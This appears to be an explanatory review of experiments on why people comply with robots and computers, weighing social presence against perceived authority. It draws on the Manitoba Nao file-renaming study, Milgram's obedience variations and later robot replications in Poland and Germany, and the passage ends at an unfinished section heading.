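# Why people do what machines ask: telling social presence apart from perceived authority

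## What social presence and authority are, and why they are hard to tell apart

People often do what a machine asks, even when the request is tedious or leaves them worse off. Psychologists, communication researchers and roboticists study this mainly through experiments in which a robot, a voice or a computer program makes a request and the researchers count how many people comply. Two explanations recur in their work. One is social presence, the sense that one is dealing with someone who is there and takes notice. The other is perceived authority, the belief that whoever is asking is entitled to be followed. Both lead to the same behaviour, so a study can show that people comply without showing why.

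*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) describes one such experiment at the University of Manitoba, which two of the team retold in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). Volunteers sat at a computer changing file name endings from .jpg to .png. The researchers had told them, twice aloud and once in writing, that they could leave whenever they liked. The experimenter in the room was a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. When a tired volunteer tried to stop, the robot first replied, "Please continue. We need more data." If the volunteer insisted, its replies became more demanding. Volunteers argued with the robot and offered it compromises, and some thought it might be broken, but 46 per cent kept at the task for the full 80 minutes.

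Several motives could explain that result. A volunteer may have found it awkward to walk out on the robot, as it would be to walk out on a person. The robot was running the session, so it may have seemed to be in charge. The researchers had introduced it as an advanced artificial intelligence, so it may have seemed to know better than the volunteer how much data was enough. Or the volunteer may have cared little about the robot and carried on because the researchers evidently wanted the files renamed. *Aye, robot* (2014), on the university's news site UM Today, quotes the team's own summary that the robot "had an authoritative social presence", which combines two of these motives.

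### Compliance, obedience and trust

*Social Influence* (Cialdini and Goldstein, 2004), a review of the psychology of requests, defines compliance as acquiescence to a request. The request can be explicit or implied, as long as the person recognises that they are being urged to respond in a particular way. A person can comply without agreeing. Participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, for example, followed orders to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, even though they were plainly opposed to doing so.

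Obedience is compliance with an order from someone seen as entitled to give it. A driver who pulls over for a police officer obeys, whereas one who lets another car merge only complies with a request. Conformity to a group needs no request. In Solomon Asch's experiments on judging the length of lines, participants heard other people agree on a wrong answer and had to decide whether to give it too.

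Trust is harder to keep apart, because many robotics researchers treat compliance as a measure of it. *More Than Trust* (Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues, 2024) tested that practice. In the study, 46 people watched videos of robots telling someone to follow them during a fire alarm, hand over an identity document, or unplug another robot's cable. They were asked why people would comply, rather than whether people trusted the robot. Some answers mentioned trust. Others mentioned the robot's broad shoulders, which made it look like a policeman or a guide, its cuteness, or the place where the encounter happened. In the fire alarm, 93 per cent said they would comply with a large, roughly human-shaped robot, and 79 per cent with a small box on wheels. For the identity document, 38 per cent would comply with the box and 25 per cent with the human-shaped robot. These are small groups saying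 what they would do, and people are not always right about their own motives. Still, the range of answers is reason enough not to treat compliance as a measure of trust.

Trusting a machine also differs from feeling a duty to obey it. A driver can rely on a navigation system without thinking it has any right to give orders. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) argue in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* that people may treat AI systems generally as tools that give recommendations, and that relying on a tool does not make it an authority.

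### Social presence

In 1976 the telecommunications researchers John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie defined social presence as the "degree of salience of the other person in the interaction" and the resulting salience of the relationship. They meant, roughly, how much the other person stands out as a person. They also considered it a property of the medium, so media that carry facial expression and tone of voice better have more of it (Oh, Bailenson and Welch, 2018, *A Systematic Review of Social Presence*).

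Later definitions treated social presence as something the user experiences rather than a property of the medium. Biocca, Harms and Burgoon, in *Toward a More Robust Theory and Measure of Social Presence* (2003), described it as the "sense of being with another". Lee, in *Presence, explicated* (2004), defined presence as a state in which people experience virtual objects as actual ones, so social presence is the case where the object is a social actor. Biocca and Harms, in a conference abstract in ISPR's *Presence at ICA 2004* (2004), wrote of "another human being or intelligence". Under these definitions, a robot or a program can have social presence with no human at the other end, which the 1976 wording did not clearly allow.

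Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. The one that Harms and Biocca (2004), in *Internal Consistency and Reliability of the Networked Minds Measure of Social Presence*, tested has 36 items, many of them in mirrored pairs such as "I noticed my partner" and "My partner noticed me". People answer on a seven-point scale, and the items form six groups:

- co-presence, the sense of not being alone
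- attention paid and received
- understanding of each other's messages
- understanding of each other's feelings
- the influence of each one's feelings on the other's
- the influence of each one's behaviour on the other's

Harms and Biocca had 240 students talk for five minutes with a person working for the researchers, either face to face, by video or by text. Face-to-face talk scored higher than the two media combined on four of the six groups of questionnaire items. On co-presence, for example, the averages were 5.11 and 4.51. Video and text did not differ reliably on four of the groups, and text scored higher on the two about understanding, although in theory video should score higher because it carries a face and a voice. Either the questionnaire misses differences between media or the theory is mistaken about them. In robot studies, a null result on such a scale is therefore weak evidence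 that two machines felt equally present.

When the partner gives orders, a presence questionnaire can also measure some of the effects of authority. In the last group of items, respondents rate how far their own behaviour depended on the partner's. Anyone who has just spent an hour following instructions ought to score high on these items, whether the partner felt like a companion or an official.

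Social presence is also different from having a body. Oh and colleagues collected 233 findings from 152 studies on what increases social presence. Eye contact, responsiveness and touch usually increased it, but making an on-screen figure more photorealistic mostly did not. In one pair of experiments, a physical robot produced more social presence than its on-screen version, but less when people could not touch it.

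### Authority and where it comes from

Philosophers divide authority by the kind of reason it supplies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a theoretical authority gives people a reason to believe something, as a doctor does with a diagnosis, while a practical authority gives them a reason to act by issuing a directive. Most theorists hold that this reason to act comes from who issued the directive, not from its content. For Robert Paul Wolff, to obey is to do what a person says "because he tells you to do it". Joseph Raz added that a directive replaces some of the reasons a person already had. For example, an employee who thinks a different task would be more efficient sets that opinion aside when the manager decides, though the manager's authority may not extend to dangerous or immoral tasks.

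The two explanations imply different behavior. Someone who follows a robot because of its authority should follow other orders from the same source about as readily, if they fall within its remit, and should stop on learning that the source had no right to give them. Someone who follows it because of its presence is responding to the sense that someone is in the room, so a plea could work as well as a command.

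Perceived authority is the belief that an authority is legitimate. Philosophers mostly ask when authority is legitimate, but for an experiment, it only matters whether people think it is. That belief can rest on position, knowledge or delegation.

The first two come from John French and Bertram Raven's 1959 list of the bases of social power. Authority of position comes from a role, such as experimenter, supervisor or officer. Authority of knowledge comes from being thought to know better. It is close to what philosophers call theoretical authority, except that people often act on expert advice without forming a belief of their own. Cialdini and Goldstein use this division to separate obedience to rank from mere compliance with an expert. The two kinds of authority often occur together. Milgram's experimenter ran the session and was also presumed to understand the shock machine. French and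 Raven also list referent power, which rests on liking and identifying with the other party. It looks much more like social presence than like rank, so the overlap between social presence and authority predates social robots.

Delegation matters more for machines than for most people. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), a study of robots as coaches, uses "delegated authority" for informal authority that a superior grants a subordinate, and predicts that robots will have it in training, rescue work and healthcare. A machine can also have authority that nobody granted, if people think it speaks for its designer, its owner or the experimenter. This is borrowed authority, and it depends on source attribution, a person's belief about who the machine's request really comes from.

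### Why swapping a human for a robot does not settle it

The Manitoba team also ran the session with a human experimenter, a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, and 86 per cent of those volunteers lasted the 80 minutes. The gap of 40 percentage points between human and robot does not isolate the effect of authority, because the swap changed at least four things at once. The man presumably seemed more like someone who would notice and mind. He had the status of an adult in a lab coat, while the robot had a child's voice. Volunteers had reason to doubt the robot's competence but not his, and some did suspect a malfunction. The sponsor also changed. The researchers said they were testing the robot for the engineering department, so volunteers might have seen its orders as output from a prototype. The differences may even have had opposing effects, since a talking robot is a novelty and may hold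 attention better than a man at a desk.

Keeping the same robot in the same role removes only some of this. Chang, Rea and colleagues, in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (2025), showed videos of a robot museum guide to 942 people in Taiwan, who imagined themselves as the visitor. For half of them, the robot gave clipped answers and moved predictably. For the other half, it chatted freely, replied after irregular pauses, adjusted its path while moving and commented on the visitor's actions with its back turned. The researchers expected the second version to seem more authoritative and therefore win more compliance. People did comply with slightly more of its requests, an average of 3.53 out of four against 3.42, but they rated it as less authoritative, at 3.87 against 4.09 on a seven-point scale.

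A mediation analysis splits an effect into the part that runs through a measured belief and the part that does not. The chatty version lowered perceived authority by 0.21 points, and each point of perceived authority was associated with 0.10 more requests followed, so this path reduced the number of requests followed by about 0.02. All other paths together increased it by 0.13, for a net increase of 0.11.

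It is unclear what the other paths were. Chang and colleagues favor the view that the robot did gain a kind of authority, which their question missed. They had asked, "How much did you feel the presence of an authority in the room?", and some people may have answered about the museum or the researchers. The question also combines presence and authority. They concede that the chatty robot may simply have been better company, which would make this a result about social presence. That seems the more natural reading, since compliance was higher while rated authority was lower. However, the effects are tiny, and nothing was at stake because "donating" 1,000 yen meant clicking yes and watching an actor hand over coins.

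### The pull of the experiment itself

Being in an experiment would also influence people, even with no robot in the room. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, asked some acquaintances for a favour and, when they agreed, asked them to do five push-ups. They typically asked why, while others who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment typically asked where to do them.

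Orne had been looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. His team gave participants a stack of about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and left. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, while the participants were still working. In a second version, cards told participants to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next. They continued for hours, and explained afterwards that they had thought it was an endurance test or something similar. These results make 80 minutes of renaming files look less remarkable, although the groups had only three or four people each and Orne called the work highly informal.

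Orne explained such behaviour by the wish to be a good subject and help the study succeed. Participants look for signs of what the researchers hope to find. He called these signs demand characteristics, the "totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". They include campus rumour, the recruitment notice and the laboratory itself. Acting on these cues differs in principle from obeying authority, because a good subject is trying to help rather than deferring. The two are difficult to separate in a laboratory, since the researcher the subject wants to help is also the person in charge.

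Demand characteristics common to a human and a robot condition can explain much of the compliance in both, but not a gap between them. As a precaution, the coaching study kept its human coach to the same kind of pre-scripted statements as the robots and dropped five participants who recognised the prompts from Milgram's work.

### What an experiment has to establish

What an experiment shows about why people comply depends on what the researchers varied, what they held constant and what the participants believed. If presence is the cause, compliance should fall when the machine is moved out of the room or reduced to text while its role stays the same. If position is the cause, compliance should fall when the same machine's role is changed from supervisor to assistant. Visible mistakes should weaken the machine's authority of knowledge, and telling participants that the researchers do not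 mind whether they comply should weaken its borrowed authority.

Participants' beliefs are the part that experimenters most often leave unchecked. Suri and colleagues told some participants that ChatGPT had chosen a rule and others that a fellow user of the same online platform had. Participants could continue only after correctly answering a question about who chose it. This check shows that they took in the label, but not whether they also thought the researchers wanted the rule followed. A question at the end may not reveal that either. Orne warned of a "pact of ignorance" in which participants suspect that knowing too much will spoil their data, experimenters don't want to lose the data, and so neither side presses the question.

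## Milgram's variations: how near the authority is and who gives the order

Between August 1961 and May 1962, Stanley Milgram ran 23 versions of one experiment with 780 people. In some versions the scientist giving the orders left the room, and in others someone who was not a scientist gave them in person. No machine gave the orders, so these versions can separate the effect of nearness from that of status without any doubt about whether whoever gives the orders counts as someone.

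Milgram, in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), describes the procedure. A member of the public, paid $4.50, thought he was helping with a study of memory. He read word pairs to a "learner", an actor whom the experimenter had strapped into a chair in the next room. For each wrong answer, he had to give a stronger electric shock, using a row of 30 switches from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. In the version that served as Milgram's standard of comparison, the learner mentioned a heart condition, demanded to be let out at 150 volts, screamed at 270 and made no sound after 330. When participants hesitated, the experimenter had four set phrases, or prods, to use in order:

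1. "Please continue."
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

Milgram counted people as obedient if they reached 450 volts. Of 40 participants, 26 did so when the experimenter sat a few feet away. When he stayed in the room but let participants choose the shock level, only one of 40 went that far and most kept to the lowest switches, so his presence alone did not make people give strong shocks.

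The counts below come from Milgram or from *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014), which checked them against data sheets in the Yale archive.

| Who gave the orders | Where he was | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Yale experimenter | In the room | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Yale experimenter | On the telephone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Yale experimenter | On a recording | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Ordinary man, on his own initiative | In the room | 4 of 20 (20%) |
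| Ordinary man whom the experimenter had put in charge | In the room | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Two experimenters who disagreed | In the room | 0 of 20 |
| Ordinary man, with the experimenter as the victim | In the room | 0 of 20 |
| Experimenter, with a second experimenter as the victim | In the room | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Experimenter from an unknown firm in Bridgeport | In the room | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |

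The sessions varied more than the table suggests. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four prods, so some participants faced more persuasion than others. About a fifth of participants said a year later that they had seriously doubted the shocks were real.

### Taking the experimenter out of the room

In the telephone version, the experimenter explained the task in person, left, and gave his remaining orders by phone. This changed his presence but not his status as a Yale scientist, and obedience fell by almost two thirds. In some sessions he came back after a participant had refused him over the phone, and Milgram reports that he could often get the person to resume.

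This result doesn't isolate the effect of social presence, because the experimenter on the phone also could not see the switches. Several participants took advantage of that and gave weaker shocks than he had ordered. Some assured him that they were raising the voltage while they repeatedly pressed the lowest switch. These people still found it hard to refuse him openly, so he had kept some of his authority, but he could no longer check on them. Milgram thought that obedience in the laboratory depended heavily on face-to-face contact and the surveillance that came with it. An experimenter who watched by camera from another room, or one who sat beside the participant but could not see the switches, would have helped to separate the effects of presence and surveillance.

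Distance may also have weakened the experimenter's authority as an expert. A scientist who hears the screams and says the shocks do no lasting damage is more convincing than one who cannot hear them. Pasqual Gino, a 43-year-old water inspector, phoned the experimenter three times and went on to 450 volts, although he thought the learner might be dead. He said afterwards that he would not have been nervous with the experimenter in the room, explaining, "You know better than I." He also said he had relied on Yale to know what was going on.

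When the instructions were recorded, 15 of 40 people obeyed fully, compared with nine of 40 when they were given live by telephone. This further complicates the case for presence, because a live voice should feel more like someone who is there than a recording does. The difference of six people could easily be chance, and participants in both versions had a number to call, but there is no sign here that the live voice increased obedience.

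Nick Haslam and colleagues combined 21 of the versions in a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the odds of an outcome when the other features stay the same. The experimenter's absence cut the odds of full obedience by roughly two thirds. The evidence for an effect of distance therefore comes from more than the telephone version, although two of the four versions they coded as distant also put an ordinary man in charge.

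### Changing who gives the order

Milgram also tested orders from someone who was in the room but lacked the experimenter's status. A second actor posed as another participant. The experimenter explained the task without saying how strong the shocks should be, then left after a staged phone call. The actor presented raising the shock one step after every mistake as his own idea, and he kept insisting on it. Sixteen of the 20 participants defied him and stopped before the end.

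He then offered to give the shocks himself. Almost all of the 16 protested, and five physically intervened. One large man lifted him out of his chair, threw him into a corner and kept him there until he promised to stop. Participants who defied the experimenter, by contrast, had stayed polite. An insistent person nearby was clearly not enough to make participants obey or even stay polite.

But this version also has problems as a test of status. The man giving orders was present but the scientist was not, so the orders were less official and the authority was also more distant. Milgram also admitted that the experimenter's exit was awkward and that his authority still affected the session, since he had set up the shocks.

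A related version comes closer to isolating authority. Again the experimenter left and an apparent fellow participant chose the shock levels, but this time the experimenter had given him the authority to choose them. Eleven of 20 people continued to the highest shock, against four of 20 when the man acted on his own initiative. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20, so the evidence is modest. But it is what one would expect if one person can delegate authority to another.

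Nick Haslam and colleagues interpret the same two versions differently. They classify both men as illegitimate authorities because neither was a researcher. They suggest that obedience was low in the first case because nobody had explicitly told participants to raise the shocks, and conclude that earlier writers may have overestimated the importance of legitimacy. But grouping the two men together obscures a difference that matters here, because a man the experimenter has put in charge has some right to give directions and one who appoints himself has none.

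Milgram also put an experimenter in the victim's chair. When an ordinary man ordered the shocks, all 20 participants stopped at the experimenter's first protest. When a second experimenter gave the orders, 13 of 20 went to 450 volts, the same proportion as with an ordinary victim. Both versions had the person giving orders in the room and an experimenter as the victim demanding to be released, so the main difference was the status of the person giving orders. This makes the comparison stronger than the better-known one with the ordinary man and his system, though the match is imperfect because the cover stories also differed.

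The experimenter's rank was not enough to secure obedience either. In another version, two experimenters in identical grey coats sat at the same table and disagreed at 150 volts, one telling the participant to go on and the other to stop. Of the 20 participants, one had already quit, 18 stopped at that point, and the last stopped one step later. Nick Haslam and colleagues count four as obedient because they use a later part of the session. Some participants tried to work out which man was the boss. The experimenter who wanted to continue was as close as before and had the same title, but another scientist now contradicted him. Most participants probably wanted to stop anyway, and one of the experimenters had just given them permission.

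### From Yale to an office in Bridgeport

Milgram suspected that some of the experimenter's authority came from Yale, so he moved the experiment to a somewhat run-down commercial building in Bridgeport, a nearby industrial city, and ran it under the name of an invented firm, Research Associates of Bridgeport. The staff, procedure and payment stayed the same. The experimenter was also as near as he had been at Yale, so this version changed the institution while holding presence constant.

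Nineteen of 40 people obeyed fully. Milgram noted that this was not significantly fewer than the 26 of 40 who did so at Yale. He concluded that commands of this kind may need an institution behind them, but that it need not be a distinguished one. He pointed out that people put their money in shabby banks as well as elegant ones.

Full obedience was 17.5 percentage points higher at Yale than in Bridgeport, but with only 40 people per group, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 points higher in Bridgeport to 39 points higher at Yale. The data are compatible with either no effect of prestige or a large one. Replacing the two actors at Yale with a gentler experimenter and a tougher-looking learner reduced the number who obeyed fully to 20 of 40, almost as low as in Bridgeport. Because the experimenter still ran the session in Bridgeport, the move tested the effect of the reputation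 behind his position rather than the effect of the position.

### Obedience or belief in the science

Milgram thought that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible. However, participants in a virtual reality version of his experiment showed concern for the learner, for example by stressing the correct answers, even as they followed instructions. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, call their findings a refutation of the agentic state. The findings count against Milgram's account of what obedient people experience, but participants could have worried about the learner and still been deferring to authority.

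The main rival account comes from Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*). Their paper *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* (2012) suggests that people do harm on instruction when they identify with an authority who presents the harm as virtuous. On this view, Milgram's participants were "engaged followers" who continued because they believed in the science and saw the experimenter as its representative. This would explain many of the variations, since an ordinary man giving the orders does not represent science, and two experimenters who disagree do not represent it clearly.

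The two accounts lead to different predictions about blunt commands. If people defer to someone's right to give orders, a direct order should work at least as well as an appeal to the study's purpose. If they are instead pursuing a shared goal, an order may put them off by treating them as subordinates.

Jerry Burger partially replicated Milgram's experiment in 2009. Uzelac and Yang, in *Obedience to Authority*, an overview with the same title as Milgram's book, explain that Burger stopped at the learner's protest at 150 volts because most of Milgram's participants who passed that point had gone on to the end. He screened out vulnerable people and told the rest several times that they could leave and keep their payment. Seventy per cent continued past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's version, a difference that was not statistically significant. Elms (2009), who had worked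 with Milgram, asked how far this replicated the original. Burger's version leaves out the later stages. In Milgram's, 33 of 40 people got past 150 volts, but seven of them stopped before 450.

*Nothing by mere authority* (Haslam, Reicher and Birney, 2014) reports that when Burger's participants hesitated, 64 per cent continued after the first prod, 46 per cent after the second, 10 per cent after the third and none after the fourth. Only the fourth prod is plainly an order, but it always came after people had already resisted three times.

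To remove that problem, Alexander Haslam and his co-authors gave each participant only one of the prods, which a robot coaching study later borrowed. They recruited 100 people online, 25 for each prod, for what they described as neuroscience research on how people associate words with images. Participants saw 30 photographs of groups, beginning with the Ku Klux Klan and ending with a family on a walk, and had to choose one of five insulting words for each. The task therefore became more unpleasant as the groups became nicer. The prod appeared after every choice, above one button to continue and another to stop. A separate group of 25 judges had classified each prod as an order, a request, a justification or a reference to the needs of science.

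| Prod | Judges who called it an order | Average picture reached | Reached the last picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please continue | 4% | 21.7 | 24% |
| The experiment requires that you continue | 16% | 26.9 | 64% |
| It is absolutely essential that you continue | 36% | 23.0 | 56% |
| You have no other choice, you must continue | 76% | 19.5 | 44% |

People who read that the experiment required them to continue went reliably further than those who received the polite request or the order. Alexander Haslam and colleagues conclude that people do not naturally obey orders and instead continue because they identify with a cause.

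The first half of that conclusion goes too far. The order brought 11 of 25 people to the last picture and the polite request only six, so the order was not clearly less effective. Participants could also see that the order was untrue, because there was a stop button underneath it. The prod that appealed most to science was also the one judges most often called a justification. The two ratings rose and fell together perfectly across the four prods, so participants may have wanted any reason, not specifically a scientific one.

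Participants did not identify strongly with the researchers either, averaging 3.02 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.41 for psychological science. Alexander Haslam and his co-authors reply that people can follow a leader as the representative of a cause without identifying with him personally. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) later restaged Milgram's shock procedure in *Shock Treatment* and found that almost everyone refused to go on after the fourth prod. How strongly people identified with the experimenter rather than the learner was a good predictor of the highest shock they gave.

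A defender of the obedience reading can answer that people in authority seldom have to phrase their requests as commands. When a manager says "please send me the file", the employee treats it as an instruction. Milgram held that the experimenter's power came from what participants ascribed to him, and someone who continues because "the experiment requires" it accepts his right to say what the experiment requires. But an experimenter has no right to tell volunteers that they have no choice, so the failure of the fourth prod may show people noticing the limits of an authority they had accepted until then.

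Another of Milgram's versions supports this answer. The learner insisted on continuing, but the experimenter told the participant to stop because of the learner's heart, although he said that continuing would be valuable for the study. All 20 participants stopped, even though a commitment to the science gave them a reason to continue. The test is not decisive, because ordinary concern for a man with a weak heart, as well as the experimenter's authority, gave them a reason to stop.

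Milgram's participants gave explanations in later interviews that don't fully fit either account. In *A truth that does not always speak its name*, Haslam and Reicher report that Hollander and Turowetz (2017) found that people explained their behaviour by saying they had trusted the experimenter not to let them cause serious harm. Relatively few mentioned commitment to his scientific goals. Haslam and Reicher argue that the interviews nevertheless confirm and extend their account. The answers seem closer to authority of knowledge, the belief that the experimenter knew what was safe. But participants gave these answers after the experiment, when saying they had trusted an expert also helped excuse what they had done.

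## A robot in the role of experimenter: renaming files and giving shocks

Milgram's participants always took their orders from a man. Researchers at the University of Manitoba gave the experimenter's role to a robot, and teams in Poland and Germany have since done much the same. In Cormier and colleagues' file-renaming session, 86 per cent of volunteers with a human experimenter stayed for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46 per cent of those with a small Nao robot. The robot was clearly less effective, but it is much less clear whether the people who stayed with it were obeying it.

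### How the Manitoba session worked

The researchers said they were collecting examples for machine learning systems and asked the volunteers to provide as much data as they could. The files came in sets of 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and finally 5,000, and the volunteers did not know in advance how many sets there were.

The man and the robot who acted as experimenters were both called Jim. The robot sat upright on a desk, looked around the room and gestured when it urged people on. A hidden operator in the next room chose its words and movements, some of them on the spot. The researchers warned volunteers that the robot needed "thinking time", and a light on its chest blinked while the operator worked out a reply, according to the paper's description quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*.

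According to the World Economic Forum article, the experimenter gave up to four prods to a volunteer who tried to stop. The experimenter said in the first two that the team still needed more data, in the third that it was essential to go on, and in the fourth that the experiment required it.

Participants who still refused after the fourth prod could leave. If someone went back to work and later tried to stop again, the prods restarted from the first. They are milder than Milgram's because they leave out the claim that the participant has no choice. The first two also only repeat a need that the researchers had already announced, so a participant could accept them without seeing the robot as having any authority of its own.

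The percentages correspond to 12 of 14 people with the man and six of 13 with the robot. With groups that small, chance would produce a gap of this size a little less than one time in 20. In an earlier technical report on the same experiment, *Placing robots in positions of authority*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) concluded only that people were less obedient "to our particular robot" than to a human. That robot was knee-high and had a child's voice, which made it an unlikely authority figure, and people might have obeyed a different robot more.

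### Other bodies, and a robot under remote control

The Manitoba group tested that possibility next in *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young, 2015), keeping the file-renaming task and the 80-minute limit but varying the machine. They used a Nao that appeared to act by itself, a Nao presented as remote-controlled, a Roomba (a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner), and a computer server fitted with lights and sounds. Of 32 participants, 14 (44 per cent) obeyed to the end. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) then compared these machines with the man and the Nao from the original experiment.

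| Experimenter | Stayed to the end | People |
|---|---|---|
| Man in a lab coat | 86% | 12 of 14 |
| Nao, a small humanoid | 46% | 6 of 13 |
| Disc-shaped robot | 38% | 3 of 8 |
| Computer server | 50% | 4 of 8 |

The counts for the last two rows assume that the 32 participants were spread evenly over the four machines, which fits the published percentages.

Participants obeyed the server slightly more than the Nao, even though the Nao has a face and arms and can look at people, while the server is a box. If social presence were the main cause of obedience, they should have obeyed the Nao much more. The researchers also found no difference in obedience between participants who thought the robot was acting on its own and those who didn't, although the first group protested less. Both papers conclude that the robot's "perceived authority status" may be more strongly correlated with obedience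 than its body or its autonomy.

That conclusion may be right, but the experiment gives it little support, because a study with groups this small could miss even a large effect of the robot's body. With eight people per machine, the usual statistical test would detect a difference only if at least five more people obeyed one machine than another, a gap of more than 60 percentage points. Even the gap between the man and the Nao was only 40 points. For the disc and the server, the data are compatible with anything from a 30-point advantage for the disc to a 50-point advantage for the server.

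Ruling out the machine's body as the cause of obedience would not show that authority was the cause. Every machine in the series played the experimenter, so the researchers never varied its status to see whether obedience changed too. They have only a correlation between perceived authority and obedience, and obeying could have led people to perceive the authority. Someone who has just renamed files for 80 minutes at a machine's request has a reason to decide afterwards that the machine must have had some authority.

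The protests are just as hard to interpret. Participants typically objected more strongly to the server than to the other machines. They may have seen it as more authoritative and felt they had to argue harder to get away, or they may equally have respected it less and seen no need for tact.

### A taller robot and a second measure

Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), a Polish team, repeated the task with Pepper, a humanoid robot much larger than the Nao. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, they found that 63 per cent of participants obeyed the robot and 75 per cent obeyed a human. This 12-point gap is less than a third of the 40-point gap in Manitoba and much harder to tell from chance. Konrad Maj calls obedience to the robot "slightly lower" in SWPS University's account of the study, although the wording in the paper's abstract is "notably lower".

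Pepper's size may not fully explain its better result, because the procedures also differed. In Poland, the experimenter or robot spoke up whenever a participant showed reluctance, which included pausing work for more than ten seconds. In Manitoba, the prods came when someone tried to quit. A participant in Poland could therefore get encouragement long before wanting to leave.

The team also measured how hard people worked, which is the study's more useful contribution. Participants renamed an average of 355 files under the human and 224 under the robot. They averaged 23 seconds per file with the human and 82 with the robot. These times cannot describe a typical participant, because 224 files at 82 seconds each would take more than five hours. A few very slow people probably raised the averages. The file counts are easier to trust, and they also show people doing more work under the human.

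Maj attributes the slower work to lower motivation under a machine. People may instead have worked more slowly because they doubted that the robot could tell how fast they were going, much as some of Milgram's participants cheated when the experimenter was only on the telephone. The robot's novelty may also have distracted them, as it did in Manitoba, where volunteers asked the Nao whether it could dance and what its favourite film was. Counting only who stayed to the end would have missed most of the difference between the two supervisors.

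### Shocks, and the ceiling effect

Three members of the same team, Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dariusz Doliński, had already used a robot as the experimenter in Milgram's procedure in 2023, in a study described in Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*. After the researchers excluded anyone likely to know Milgram's work, 20 people took orders from a robot and 20 from a professor. For ethical reasons, the shock machine had only ten buttons, ending at 150 volts. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten. The two who refused the professor stopped at buttons seven and nine, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at button eight.

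Identical rates of 90 per cent are not strong evidence that a robot has as much authority as a professor, because there may be a difference that the scale can't show. When nearly everyone reaches the top of a scale, it can no longer distinguish between groups, which is called a ceiling effect. Even if the professor could have taken most people to 300 volts and the robot only to 200, their results would look the same on a machine that stops at 150.

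Milgram's results suggest that stopping at 150 volts hides much of the disobedience that might have distinguished a robot from a man. In his standard version, half of the people who defied the experimenter did so only after that point. The Polish researchers had reason to expect this problem. In an earlier partial replication that Doliński and his colleagues ran with human experimenters, which The Psychologist covered, 90 per cent of people also continued to the end.

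The small groups add to the problem. Even without a ceiling, 18 of 20 in both groups would be compatible with a true gap of about 20 percentage points in either direction. This result could therefore easily have occurred even if the robot had less influence than a human, by as much as Pepper did in the file-renaming study.

The ceiling also makes it impossible to separate the causes. If a laboratory, a professor's invitation and a gradual series of steps together are enough to take nine people in ten to 150 volts, adding or removing a robot's presence or rank can hardly change that proportion. The experiment shows only that giving the orders through a robot did not make people balk, although they believed they were hurting someone. Maj says that, to the team's knowledge, no earlier study had shown this.

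Researchers can avoid a ceiling effect by choosing a task that about half of people refuse, or by using a finer measure than completion, such as how many prods each person needed. In the Manitoba task, about half of people refused when the experimenter was a robot, but 86 per cent completed the task for the man, which left little room for a more imposing human to raise the rate.

### An instructor on a screen

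A German experiment used a task without this problem. Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?*, asked 60 women, mostly first-year psychology students, to carry out up to 18 increasingly embarrassing instructions. The researchers recruited only women because men in a preliminary survey had rated all the tasks as less uncomfortable than women had. They presented the session as a trial of a new creativity test. It began with finding rhymes for "tree" and went on to dancing the chicken dance, imitating a monkey and throwing a coffee cup on the floor.

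For half the women, the instructor was an animated character called Gloria Smith, and for the rest she was an amateur actor who used the same script. Both seemed to be on a live video call, but the actor's part was a set of recorded clips that a hidden experimenter played at the right moments. When a woman refused a task, the instructor asked again, then rephrased the instruction, and ended the session if the woman still refused.

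Forty-five per cent of the women completed all 18 tasks, which left plenty of room for a difference in either direction, but the averages were similar, at 14.27 tasks with the animated character and 14.43 with the actor. The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about five times as likely if the instructors were equally effective as under the alternative they tested. This is better evidence of equality than just failing to find a difference, although a true gap of two tasks remains possible.

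The women's ratings of the two instructors help more in explaining why they obeyed. They found the actor more attractive than the animated character (3.67 against 2.63 on a five-point scale) and more likeable (3.50 against 2.93), but did not rate her as having more authority. If people had obeyed because they liked the instructor, they should have obeyed the actor more. Instead, obedience was similar for both instructors, as were the ratings of authority. However, liking is only one part of social presence, and the researchers did not ask how present each instructor seemed.

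Schneeberger and colleagues suggest that physical presence may matter less than Milgram thought, since almost half of the women obeyed someone who was not in the room. But no group had an instructor in the room, so the experiment doesn't show how many more would have obeyed one. Putting the human on a screen may have removed the advantage that the man in Manitoba had over the Nao.

A 2017 study by Isabelle Menne, which Schneeberger and colleagues summarise, makes that explanation less certain. Menne had a Nao robot or a human give eight similar orders, such as tearing a page out of a book. Seventy-seven per cent of participants carried out every order from the human, and 76 per cent carried out every order from the robot.

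### Whether the robot only passes on the laboratory's authority

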